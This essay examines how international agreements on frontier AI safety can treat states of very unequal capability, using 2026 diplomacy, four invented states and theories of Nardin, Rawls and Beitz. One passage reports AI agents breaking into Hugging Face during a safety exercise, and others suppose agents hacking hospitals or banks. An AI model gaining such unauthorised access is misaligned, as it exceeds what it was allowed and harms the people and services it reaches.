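# International agreements on frontier AI safety standards among states of unequal capability

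## What equal rules mean and how unequal states are in AI

In an international agreement on frontier AI safety standards, governments accept common rules for testing, securing, reporting on or limiting the most capable AI systems. The governments that would have to agree are in very different positions. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Most other states cannot build one, but they can buy access to those systems, run copies of some of them, and be harmed when one fails. By December 2026, governments had a Council of Europe treaty that had not entered into force, several forums for discussion, a declaration on supply chains, and some promises between the United States and China.

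People who want such an agreement usually want it to treat states equally, but they do not always mean the same thing by "equally", and this causes some of their disagreement.

### Equal standing, equal rules and equal shares

Sovereign equality is the principle that states are equal in legal standing, whatever their size. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter makes it the basis of the United Nations, and most international organisations repeat it in their founding documents. The principle developed as the Holy Roman Empire broke up, leaving Europe with many small, newly independent territories. Jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel, wanted a legal reason for large states to leave their small neighbours alone. Part of their argument drew on Thomas Hobbes's description of the state as an artificial man. They reasoned by analogy that states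 are equal because people are equal by nature.

*Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System* (Viola, Snidal and Zürn, 2015) distinguishes four kinds of equality among states. Functional equality means that every state counts as a state and may run its own affairs without interference. Legal equality means that courts treat like cases alike and that international law binds all states equally. Political equality concerns states' say in decisions, which varies considerably in practice. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, but votes in the International Monetary Fund are weighted by members' material power, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto. Sovereign equality does not include the fourth kind, resource equality, which would mean equal territory, money, expertise or technology.

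A formally equal rule is one whose text gives every party the same rights and duties, whatever its power or wealth. Distributive equality means that the parties' shares of capability, benefits or burdens are equal or have been deliberately made more equal.

In a block of four flats, each owner has one vote at the owners' meeting and the same right to sue a neighbour, whatever the size of the flat. This is the domestic counterpart of sovereign equality. If the owners ban running machinery after ten at night, the rule is formally equal because its wording covers all four alike. But if one owner has a joinery workshop in the basement and the other three own nothing louder than a vacuum cleaner, the rule costs the joiner some evening income and the others almost nothing. All four sleep better, and the joiner still owns the workshop and keeps the money it earns. Distributive equality would require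 a further arrangement, such as shared use of the workshop or a split of its profits.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour one party. If the rule instead barred anyone from installing a new workshop, it would apply to all four owners in the same words but permanently protect the joiner from competition. Viola and colleagues make the same point about states, noting that a law may apply equally to all of them yet serve the interests of only some. The text of a rule is therefore enough to establish whether it is formally equal, but finding out whom it benefits requires looking beyond the text.

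Equal standing also does little to equalise a negotiation. Viola and colleagues argue that states with more resources and less need of a deal have a strong advantage in setting its terms. They add that weaker states will hesitate to commit for years to an arrangement that a stronger state can exploit, which gives the stronger state a reason to accept limits on its own conduct. In return, it takes most of the gains and shapes the procedures in its favour. They also warn that once an institution can decide against its members' stated wishes, enforcement is likely to become selective and legal equality may suffer.

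### Four terms from AI policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" excludes, for example, a program that only reads X-rays. A system at the frontier this year will be ordinary a few years later, and a rule about frontier AI will then cover different systems from the ones it was written for.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Training adjusts the millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine what a system can do. Specialists measure the compute used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute comes from physical chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so a government can count it more easily than talent or ideas.

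A safety standard is a stated requirement for testing, securing, reporting on or limiting an AI system. An early Chinese example is the framework of Z.ai, a developer, and Concordia, an AI safety organisation. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate article by Lee and Hedlin, describes how the framework sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model is safe to publish in full. The developer releases a yellow-zone model in stages, limits access to authorised researchers, or keeps the model on its own servers while evaluators study it. A red-zone model stays unreleased until a review is complete.

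A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

### The size of the gap

The simplest measure of inequality in AI is how many models each state's developers release. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which counts 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. The index's "notable" category is wider than the frontier, since it can include models that are not among the world's most capable. Lee and Hedlin give no Chinese count, though they describe the United States and China as the two leading AI powers. Developers in most of the UN's 193 member states presumably released none.

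Testing capacity follows a different pattern. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost $90 million. Britain, which released one notable model, thus spends about six times as much on its main public testing body as the United States, which released 59. The gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not erase it, but Lee and Hedlin name no budget document for either figure, so a drafter should check both against the American appropriation and the British government's accounts before relying on them.

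China differs from both. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, and its Cyberspace Administration recently began to require safety testing, ways of tracing models, and safeguards against loss of control. But it has no central body comparable to CAISSI. Responsibility is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced people work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best model or inspect its internal records. A state can therefore be quite capable of building frontier AI but much less able to judge it.

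Compute is harder to assign to countries. The chips may sit in one state, belong to a company from another, and serve a customer in a third. Chinese firms can rent computing power in data centres abroad, for example. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, states that the US Commerce Department moved in mid-November to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in such overseas centres. Counting compute by location would credit that capacity to the host country, while counting it by use would credit part of it to China. The two methods could give quite different national shares, so a treaty that relies on such shares has to specify which method it uses.

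The United States also has some control over how much compute other countries can get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry. On the same day, President Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that becomes policy, any state that hoped to host American-built compute will lose the chance, so the effect will extend far beyond China.

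Estimates of the American lead over China vary with who is estimating and what they are estimating. Trump put the lead at one to two years at the time of his September summit with President Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. A country can trail by years in chips and by less in models, because its engineers can use more of the weaker chips or find more efficient methods. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave no number but told a panel that the United States holds an advantage and that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. It would be unwise to base a treaty timetable on any of these statements, because none is a measurement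 and Trump and Bessent both had reasons to describe the American position as strong.

States are less unequal in using AI than in building it. Some developers, including Chinese ones whose models are improving quickly, publish the weights of their systems. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer can see much less of how people use or misuse it. A state with no developers of its own may therefore have capable AI systems running on its territory while knowing little about how they were tested.

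### What exists in December 2026, and whom it binds

A government signs a treaty to show support for the text and ratifies it, usually after domestic approval, to consent to be bound. The treaty's obligations begin only when it enters into force, which normally requires a minimum number of ratifications. A political declaration involves none of these steps, so a government can break the promises it made in one without violating international law.

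| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal position | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Network of safety institutes | Testing bodies of a group of governments | Not binding | Methods of testing |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Not binding on states | Assessment of evidence |
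| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Not binding | Discussion of AI governance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese initiative | No safety duty established | Cooperation on AI |
| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Political declaration | Security of AI supply chains |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Political commitments | Exchange of views; alerts about incidents |

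The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls it the "first-ever international legally binding treaty in this field". That description fits the type of document, but the convention does not yet bind anyone to carry it out. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

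The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is a signatory but not a member state, so four more are needed, at least three of them from members. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, as Mobile World Live reported when the first governments signed. Even if four governments had ratified the day after the Dutch list appeared, the convention could not have entered into force before 2027. By December 2026 it had been open for signature for 27 months, longer than the lead Trump claims for the United States, so two leading states could swap places in the time a treaty of this kind takes to become law.

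Signing still has some effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The article also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who describes the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation somewhat and does not require it to change its domestic law at once. Entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties, a standing body that would interpret the convention and monitor its implementation but would not have the powers of a court. Portfolio suggests that this prospect is one reason governments are cautious.

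If the convention enters into force, it will require parties to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to take measures against them, and to consider bans or moratoria on certain uses. It contains no test that a frontier model must pass before release. Each party may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks by other appropriate means. This choice matters because private companies build most frontier systems. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Overheid.nl lists no American declaration on the point.

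The remaining multilateral arrangements are looser. The network of safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as founding members. It lets government testers compare methods, but its founding document is a mission statement that doesn't require members to share test results or model access with each other.

At the United Nations, General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, whose experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, describes it as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General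 Assembly mandate. The post also finds that delegations said very little about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security, and that access to the technology was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments. Wide attendance gives the Dialogue some legitimacy, but it creates no duty to test or report.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the 2026 conference, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, as Asia Times (2026) reported. The number of partners shows diplomatic reach, but it is not evidence that any of them accepted a safety duty or that the partnerships amount to a set of common safety rules.

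The American counterpart is Pax Silica, an initiative on technology supply chains that began with a declaration in December 2025. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), the signatories say they will cooperate to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, energy, communications and computer networks. The text is a declaration, and the terms VOA reports are calls for coordinated action, so it is probably not legally binding. It aims to keep technology secure from outsiders and has no reported requirement on how signatories test their own models. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao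 Ning, responded that Beijing opposes closed and exclusive groupings in the field.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The arrangement between the two leading states is the only one on the list that is limited to them and devoted to risks from the most advanced systems. It started at Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). At the Washington summit in late September, they named the dialogue and agreed to add a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is the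 Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The United States and China agreed to have a channel well before one was working. In mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism was not yet operational and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could in time lead to shared standards, but it does not commit either side to adopt the other's tests.

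Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts differ on what they added. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI and that Washington had not yet published its own account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged joint work to keep AI under human control. Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or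 how the two countries would apply them.

International law does not strictly require an agreement to be in writing, so the military understanding could be binding. But without a common text, there is little evidence that either president meant to accept a legal duty, and even less of what that duty would cover. These accounts of Shenzhen contain no report that the incident channel had started operating. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

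There are practical reasons for the delay. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the work. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. In one such case in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two triggers would produce very different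 numbers of alerts, since many intrusions do no serious damage.

In the autumn, neither the United States nor China had the domestic systems Triolo describes. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. An accord between the White House and leading AI companies commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting those problems and does not require the companies to tell a regulator. China has the legal authority but no single technical body to use it. Even a staffed and equipped channel between the two governments might therefore carry little information, because a government cannot pass on an incident that its companies have not reported.

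### Four invented states

The worked examples in later sections use four invented states, because figures for real countries are uncertain and readers already have opinions about them. "Frontier compute" here means compute suitable for frontier AI, counted in the state where the chips are located.

| State | Share of frontier compute | Large computing sites | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
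| A | 70% | 50 | 200 |
| B | 20% | 15 | 60 |
| C | 8% | 5 | 10 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |

D has no large site, so its 2% of the compute is in small installations. A and B each have four testers for every large site, C has two, and D has no testers. In this example, states with less compute have fewer testers, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The British and American budgets show that this need not be the case.

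Suppose the four states adopt a rule that each must test every frontier model trained on its territory before the developer releases it. All four sign with equal standing and take on the same duty, so sovereign equality and formal equality both hold. Nearly all the testing falls to A and B, where most of the compute is. After a year of perfect compliance, the shares of compute could still be 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent. If a developer in D trained a frontier model, D would have the same duty to test it as A would, but nobody to carry out the test.

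Equal votes also do not give the four states equal practical weight. With one vote each, B, C and D together have three quarters of the votes but only 30% of the compute. The rule would cover only that 30% if A stayed outside the agreement, but 98% if D did. However, D's exposure to harm is not tied to its share of compute. An AI agent trained in A can break into a hospital network in D, and D has no testers of its own to examine the system beforehand.

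## Deciding whether restraint is enough or capability must be shared

The four invented states could follow their testing rule perfectly without changing who holds the compute. D's government might complain that it signed an agreement among equals and is as weak as before. A's government would reply that the agreement was about safety and that A never promised to share its computers. A drafter has to take a position on this dispute early, because that position determines whether the text contains only rules of conduct or also articles on technology, money and access.

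Both governments could cite Vattel's treatise of 1758. According to *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020), the treatise put two general laws at the core of the European system of states: each nation should do all it could for the happiness and perfection of the others, and each nation was free and independent. A can base its argument on independence, and D on the duty to help.

"Restraint" describes only some of what safety rules may require. A rule may forbid something, such as releasing an untested model, and a state that never does it complies without further effort. But a rule may also require work, such as testing, that someone must be able to do. An agreement with such a rule therefore assumes that the states signing it have some capability, even if it doesn't provide for sharing any.

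### The case for rules alone

The political theorist Terry Nardin set out a version of A's position in *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983). Adapting a distinction from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, he separates two kinds of association. Members of a purposive association join to get something they all want, as states do in a military alliance. Members of a practical association share only rules about how to behave while each pursues its own ends. Nardin argues that international society as a whole is a practical association. His argument runs roughly as follows:

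1. States want different and often incompatible things, and they have no common superior to rank their aims.
2. They can still accept common rules about how each pursues its aims, such as keeping treaties and respecting borders.
3. Justice among them consists in applying those rules impartially.
4. Dividing goods fairly requires an agreed purpose for dividing them, which international society as a whole lacks.

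If these steps hold, states owe each other restraint and impartial treatment, but they owe each other a share of their wealth or technology only if they have agreed to share it.

A safety rule fits the first three steps easily. The United States and China do not share a purpose in AI, since each wants to be ahead, but both can accept that an AI agent from a company in one country should not shut down a hospital in the other. I put less weight on the fourth step.

 

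An AI safety agreement aims to prevent certain kinds of harm, and someone must divide the costs of that shared task. Nardin can answer that states may form purposive associations within international society and settle their shares by bargaining. On his view, the agreement may include an article on transfers, but D had no right to one before the bargaining began.

Deciding where danger starts is also hard without considering what people value. A ban on hacking hospitals requires little agreement about what matters in life, but a ceiling on training compute requires governments to judge how much growth to give up for how much safety, and they disagree about that. A rule that looks neutral may therefore reflect one group's priorities.

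John Rawls reached a similar conclusion by another route in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He asks which principles the representatives of self-governing peoples would choose if none of them knew the size, strength or wealth of the people they represented. He thinks they would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, refrain from intervention and be equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They would also accept a limited duty of assistance to "burdened societies", whose circumstances prevent them from maintaining just or decent institutions. This duty does not require making peoples equally rich, and it ends once a burdened society can manage its own affairs.

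Rawls defends the cut-off with an example. Two countries start with the same wealth and population. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks taxing the first country to benefit the second would be wrong, because each chose freely and can live with its choice.

The example does not fit AI well. D did not start level with A, and the number of advanced chips D can buy depends partly on whether A grants export licences. Rawls allows for this kind of objection. He says that if the institutions through which peoples cooperate have unjustified distributive effects, the peoples must correct them. So a Rawlsian could accept a safety treaty that left the gap unchanged but object to one that widened it.

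Whether Rawls's duty of assistance covers AI depends on what a state needs to govern itself. Barbados is a working democracy, and the lack of a frontier data centre does not make it a burdened society. But its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in November 2026 that a country cannot protect its people if it is unable to understand and regulate AI systems, according to the Chinese-language news agency report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). If she is right, the duty would cover only the expertise a state needs to understand and regulate those systems.

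The invented states employ 270 government testers between them. Giving D ten testers, less than 4% of that total, would bring it up to C's level. But giving each state a quarter of the compute would cut A's share from 70% to 25%.

### The case for a share

Charles Beitz, a political philosopher, had argued for much more in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), using the theory of justice that Rawls had earlier developed for a single country. Part of his case is that nobody earns the oil or ore under their territory, so representatives who did not know which territory was theirs would agree to redistribute natural resources until every society had a fair chance to support just institutions and meet basic needs.

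This does little to help D, because chips, data centres and trained models are made by people. Applied to the minerals inside the chips, the argument can even support the opposite conclusion. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. If only cobalt counted, her country would be the rich party with something to share.

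Beitz's argument from interdependence is more useful to D. Rawls's domestic theory permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and he applied it to people who live and cooperate under common institutions. Beitz held that trade, investment and international bodies had joined people across borders in a similar way, so the principle should apply to them too. AI supports his premise fairly well because its supply chain and its accidents cross many borders.

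However, the principle does not require equal compute. It concerns persons, and it allows a large inequality between states if the world's poorest people do better under it than under the alternatives. Suppose that keeping frontier AI in a few guarded sites prevented disasters, and that the owners passed on part of the income or sold access cheaply. The poorest people in D might then be better off than if D had its own data centre. A drafter who followed Beitz could leave the machines where they are and share the proceeds. To justify sharing nothing, the drafter would have to show that safety alone was the best arrangement available to those people, which seems unlikely.

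The international lawyer Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), treats fairness as a combination of legitimacy and distributive justice. A rule is legitimate when states can see that it came about and operates through a proper process, and clear wording and consistent application help. Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens are divided. Franck accepts that some rules will produce unequal results, but only if the inequality also benefits everyone else, at least in proportion to what it brings those who gain most. He thinks states feel a stronger pull to comply with rules that do well on both counts.

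The four states' testing rule does well on legitimacy if all four negotiated it and its wording is clear. Its effects are harder to judge. If A's companies can advertise their models as treaty-tested and win D's hospitals as customers, A gains safety and sales, while D gains only safety. The rule may still be good for D, which had no testers and now buys systems that someone has examined. Franck gives drafters a question to ask about the text every few years, but no formula for answering it.

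Governments had this argument between 1963 and 1970, while UN committees drafted the Declaration on Friendly Relations. Koskenniemi and Kari recount that many Western delegates wanted the principle of sovereign equality to cover little more than legal standing. A British proposal of 1964 listed juridical equality, the rights inherent in sovereignty, respect for each state's personality and territory, and compliance with international duties. Delegates from former colonies, backed by the socialist states, wanted the declaration to address military, political and above all economic inequality. They tried and failed to add a right of states to dispose freely of their national wealth and natural resources, and Koskenniemi and Kari conclude that their wider effort to address inequality also achieved nothing.

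Through the failed clause, the developing states wanted to keep outsiders from interfering with their resources, whereas Beitz proposed nine years later that the world's resources be subject to redistribution. The states' push beyond legal equality was partly a demand for freedom from interference, and much the same demand appears in AI diplomacy today.

### Whether a ban needs a fair starting position

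A ban can legally bind parties that started from very unequal positions. Treaties bind the states that consent to them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes that the International Court of Justice in 1996 called consent, alongside sovereignty, "the very basis of international law". The entry argues, however, that consent explains less than lawyers suppose. Custom, the general practice that states accept as law, binds newly independent states that never had an opportunity to agree to it. A ban on some kinds of AI conduct could eventually bind D in the same way, regardless of which treaties D had signed.

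Whether restraint is morally enough depends on the rule. Some conduct would be wrong even without a treaty, and an unfair starting position doesn't excuse it. D may not let an AI agent attack a hospital abroad merely because A has more computers, just as the owner of the worst flat in a block may not start a fire in it.

Rules on the pace of development are different. Suppose that A's largest training run so far used 100 units of compute, B's used 40, C's used 5, and D has never trained a large model. Here are two ways to write a pause:

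| Wording | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No party may exceed 100 units | Stops at 100 | May grow to 100 | May grow to 100 | May grow to 100 |
| No party may exceed its own largest run | Stops at 100 | Stops at 40 | Stops at 5 | May not train |

Both sentences apply the same rule to every state, but the common ceiling lets the others catch up, while the standstill makes the existing gap legally binding. The standstill's fairness depends entirely on whether the starting position was fair. Someone worried mainly about accidents might still prefer the standstill, because under the common ceiling four states, rather than one, could end up running systems at the most dangerous permitted level. No wording removes this conflict between fairness and safety, but an expiry date would make the standstill easier for B, C and D to accept.

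A government that resents a rule may also break it. Franck's idea that fairness makes states more likely to comply is plausible, but it is a claim about behaviour that philosophical argument cannot settle.

### What governments asked for in 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches, compared with close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave these figures to Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches. The countries that mentioned AI asked for very different things.

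At a Security Council briefing on 23 September, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He was worried about the standstill in the table above, and any other rule that lets a few countries or companies decide who gets the technology. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals.

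China has used similar language since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. Such a right can mean that nobody may stop a country from building AI, or, more broadly, that others must help it do so. The narrower reading suits China because it makes American chip controls a breach, whereas the broader one would require China to share part of its own technology with poorer states. The 2023 wording supports the narrower reading more clearly, though China also presents itself as a provider of AI assistance.

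Jahangir and Hendrix quote Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, who went beyond restraint and asked for technology transfer, skills development and affordable access. South Africa's foreign minister wanted Africa to have a stake in writing the rules and tied this to processing more of its minerals on the continent.

Not all weaker states want strict rules. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. President Erdoğan of Türkiye, however, called for a UN convention on AI and said that a common legal framework was long overdue. Finland and Norway came closest to arguing for rules alone. In their appeal for control of frontier models, they call for testing before deployment, independent evaluation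 and common standards. The Norwegian government says 22 leaders supported the appeal at launch.

President Trump rejected much of this at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" and reports that he also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology. In the same speech he said that AI had some bad elements, which required great care to manage. A day later he promised joint guardrails with Xi. His statements are hard to reconcile with a global regulator, and presumably with a duty to share technology, but they leave room for restraint that the United States negotiates with one other power.

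At the same summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi asked leaders to deepen cooperation on AI but gave no details.

### The Bridgetown summit

Four days after Trump's speech, Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants. António Guterres, then in his last weeks as UN Secretary-General, asked member states to start work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put the measures into practice. The support goes beyond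 rules alone, but it falls well short of distributive equality because it would help countries apply safety measures, not build frontier models.

WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for national approaches that work together through comparable assessments, common terminology and lessons from serious incidents, but not for identical national laws. Gill had told Goldberg beforehand that the aim was not uniform global regulation. Gill also objected to treating AI risk as only a frontier-model problem, since a less advanced system can do harm wherever people use it without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. If he is right, a treaty limited to frontier models would miss many of the possible harms in D.

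Mottley told the General Assembly that every state should have had the opportunity to shape the rules for AI because AI would affect them all. Later, in Bridgetown, she agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted any purchase of a system to include the right to stop using it.

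These demands don't fit neatly on either side of the philosophical debate. Compensation and a power to disconnect would protect Barbados without giving it any ability to build AI. Nardin could accept both as rules of conduct, but they would still change the balance between buyer and seller. Using a kill switch may also cause an emergency of its own if a hospital or payment system has come to depend on the model, a problem that the exchange in Bridgetown did not settle.

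The outcome document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, so that each country has a basic level of computing power. This was the most concrete proposal to share capability itself, and its goal of a basic level is closer to Rawls's cut-off than to an equal division.

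None of this is binding. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the document as a political appeal by the hosts without firm financial commitments, and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has also proposed a capacity-building fund, which has a target but no named donors so far. He wants states to develop the framework within a year, and Gill said they could work on it at the next UN dialogue, a summit in Geneva in June 2027 and the G20 meeting in Manchester that December.

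### Consent and the unequal treaties

Those who favour rules alone can say that a state that dislikes the terms should decline to sign. Critics of this answer usually point to the treaties that Western powers imposed on China and Japan in the nineteenth century. Koskenniemi and Kari describe "ruthless gunboat diplomacy in the Far East" in a period when few diplomats seriously raised sovereign equality.

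China signed the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 after losing the First Opium War to Britain. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Supplementary agreements the next year fixed Chinese tariffs at a low level, exempted British subjects from the jurisdiction of Chinese courts, and promised Britain any privilege that China later gave another power. Japan signed its first treaty with the United States in 1854, with an American squadron offshore. Under a commercial treaty signed in 1858, Japan lost control of its tariffs, and American consuls tried Americans accused of crimes in Japan.

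China and Japan formally consented to the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century. The treaties were unfair partly because they were signed under force or the prospect of it, and partly because the main privileges went to one side. A modern safety treaty with identical duties would avoid one-sided wording, but that alone might not help much. If Britain had given Chinese consuls the same jurisdiction over Chinese subjects in London that British consuls had over British subjects in China, the clause would have been fully reciprocal but almost useless to China, because so few Chinese merchants were in London.

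Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. When the convention was negotiated in 1968 and 1969, a group of developing states wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western states resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that signs an AI agreement because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips can therefore complain that the agreement is unfair, but it probably has no legal ground for escaping it.

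A useful test is whether refusing would leave D worse off than before. If A offers to lend testers only to states that join, D can refuse and lose nothing it already had. If A threatens to cut off AI services that D's hospitals already use, refusing would harm D, so its signature is much weaker evidence of what it thinks of the rules. This test does not rule out all pressure. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept certain AI security principles to gain access to markets, and such a condition may be the only leverage importing countries have over developers.

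Japan's escape from its treaties is also relevant to gatekeeping. Western governments justified their consular courts by saying that Japanese law did not meet the standards of civilised nations. The 1858 treaty with the United States let either side seek revision after July 1872, but Japan needed American agreement, and a Japanese mission to Washington that year came home without it. Japan then rewrote its legal codes on European models. The consular courts closed in 1899, and Japan recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911. For four decades, other governments had set the standard and decided whether Japan met it, and by the end of that period Japan had imposed similar terms on Korea.

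A safety standard addresses real hazards, which the standard of civilisation mostly did not. But a leading state that refuses to supply a technology until the buyer's institutions are good enough is making a similar argument to the one behind the standard of civilisation, and governments in Asia know that precedent.

### What each position requires in the text

Each view leads to different articles, and the invented state D would receive something different under each.

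| Position | What the text would need | What D would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone (Nardin) | Bans and testing duties that apply impartially; transfers only if the parties bargain for them | Protection from untested models, if A and B comply |
| Limited assistance (Rawls) | The same rules, plus help with a stated target and an end point | Expertise until D can apply the rules itself |
| International distributive justice (Beitz) | A formula for sharing income or access, judged by its effect on the poorest people | A continuing share of the gains |
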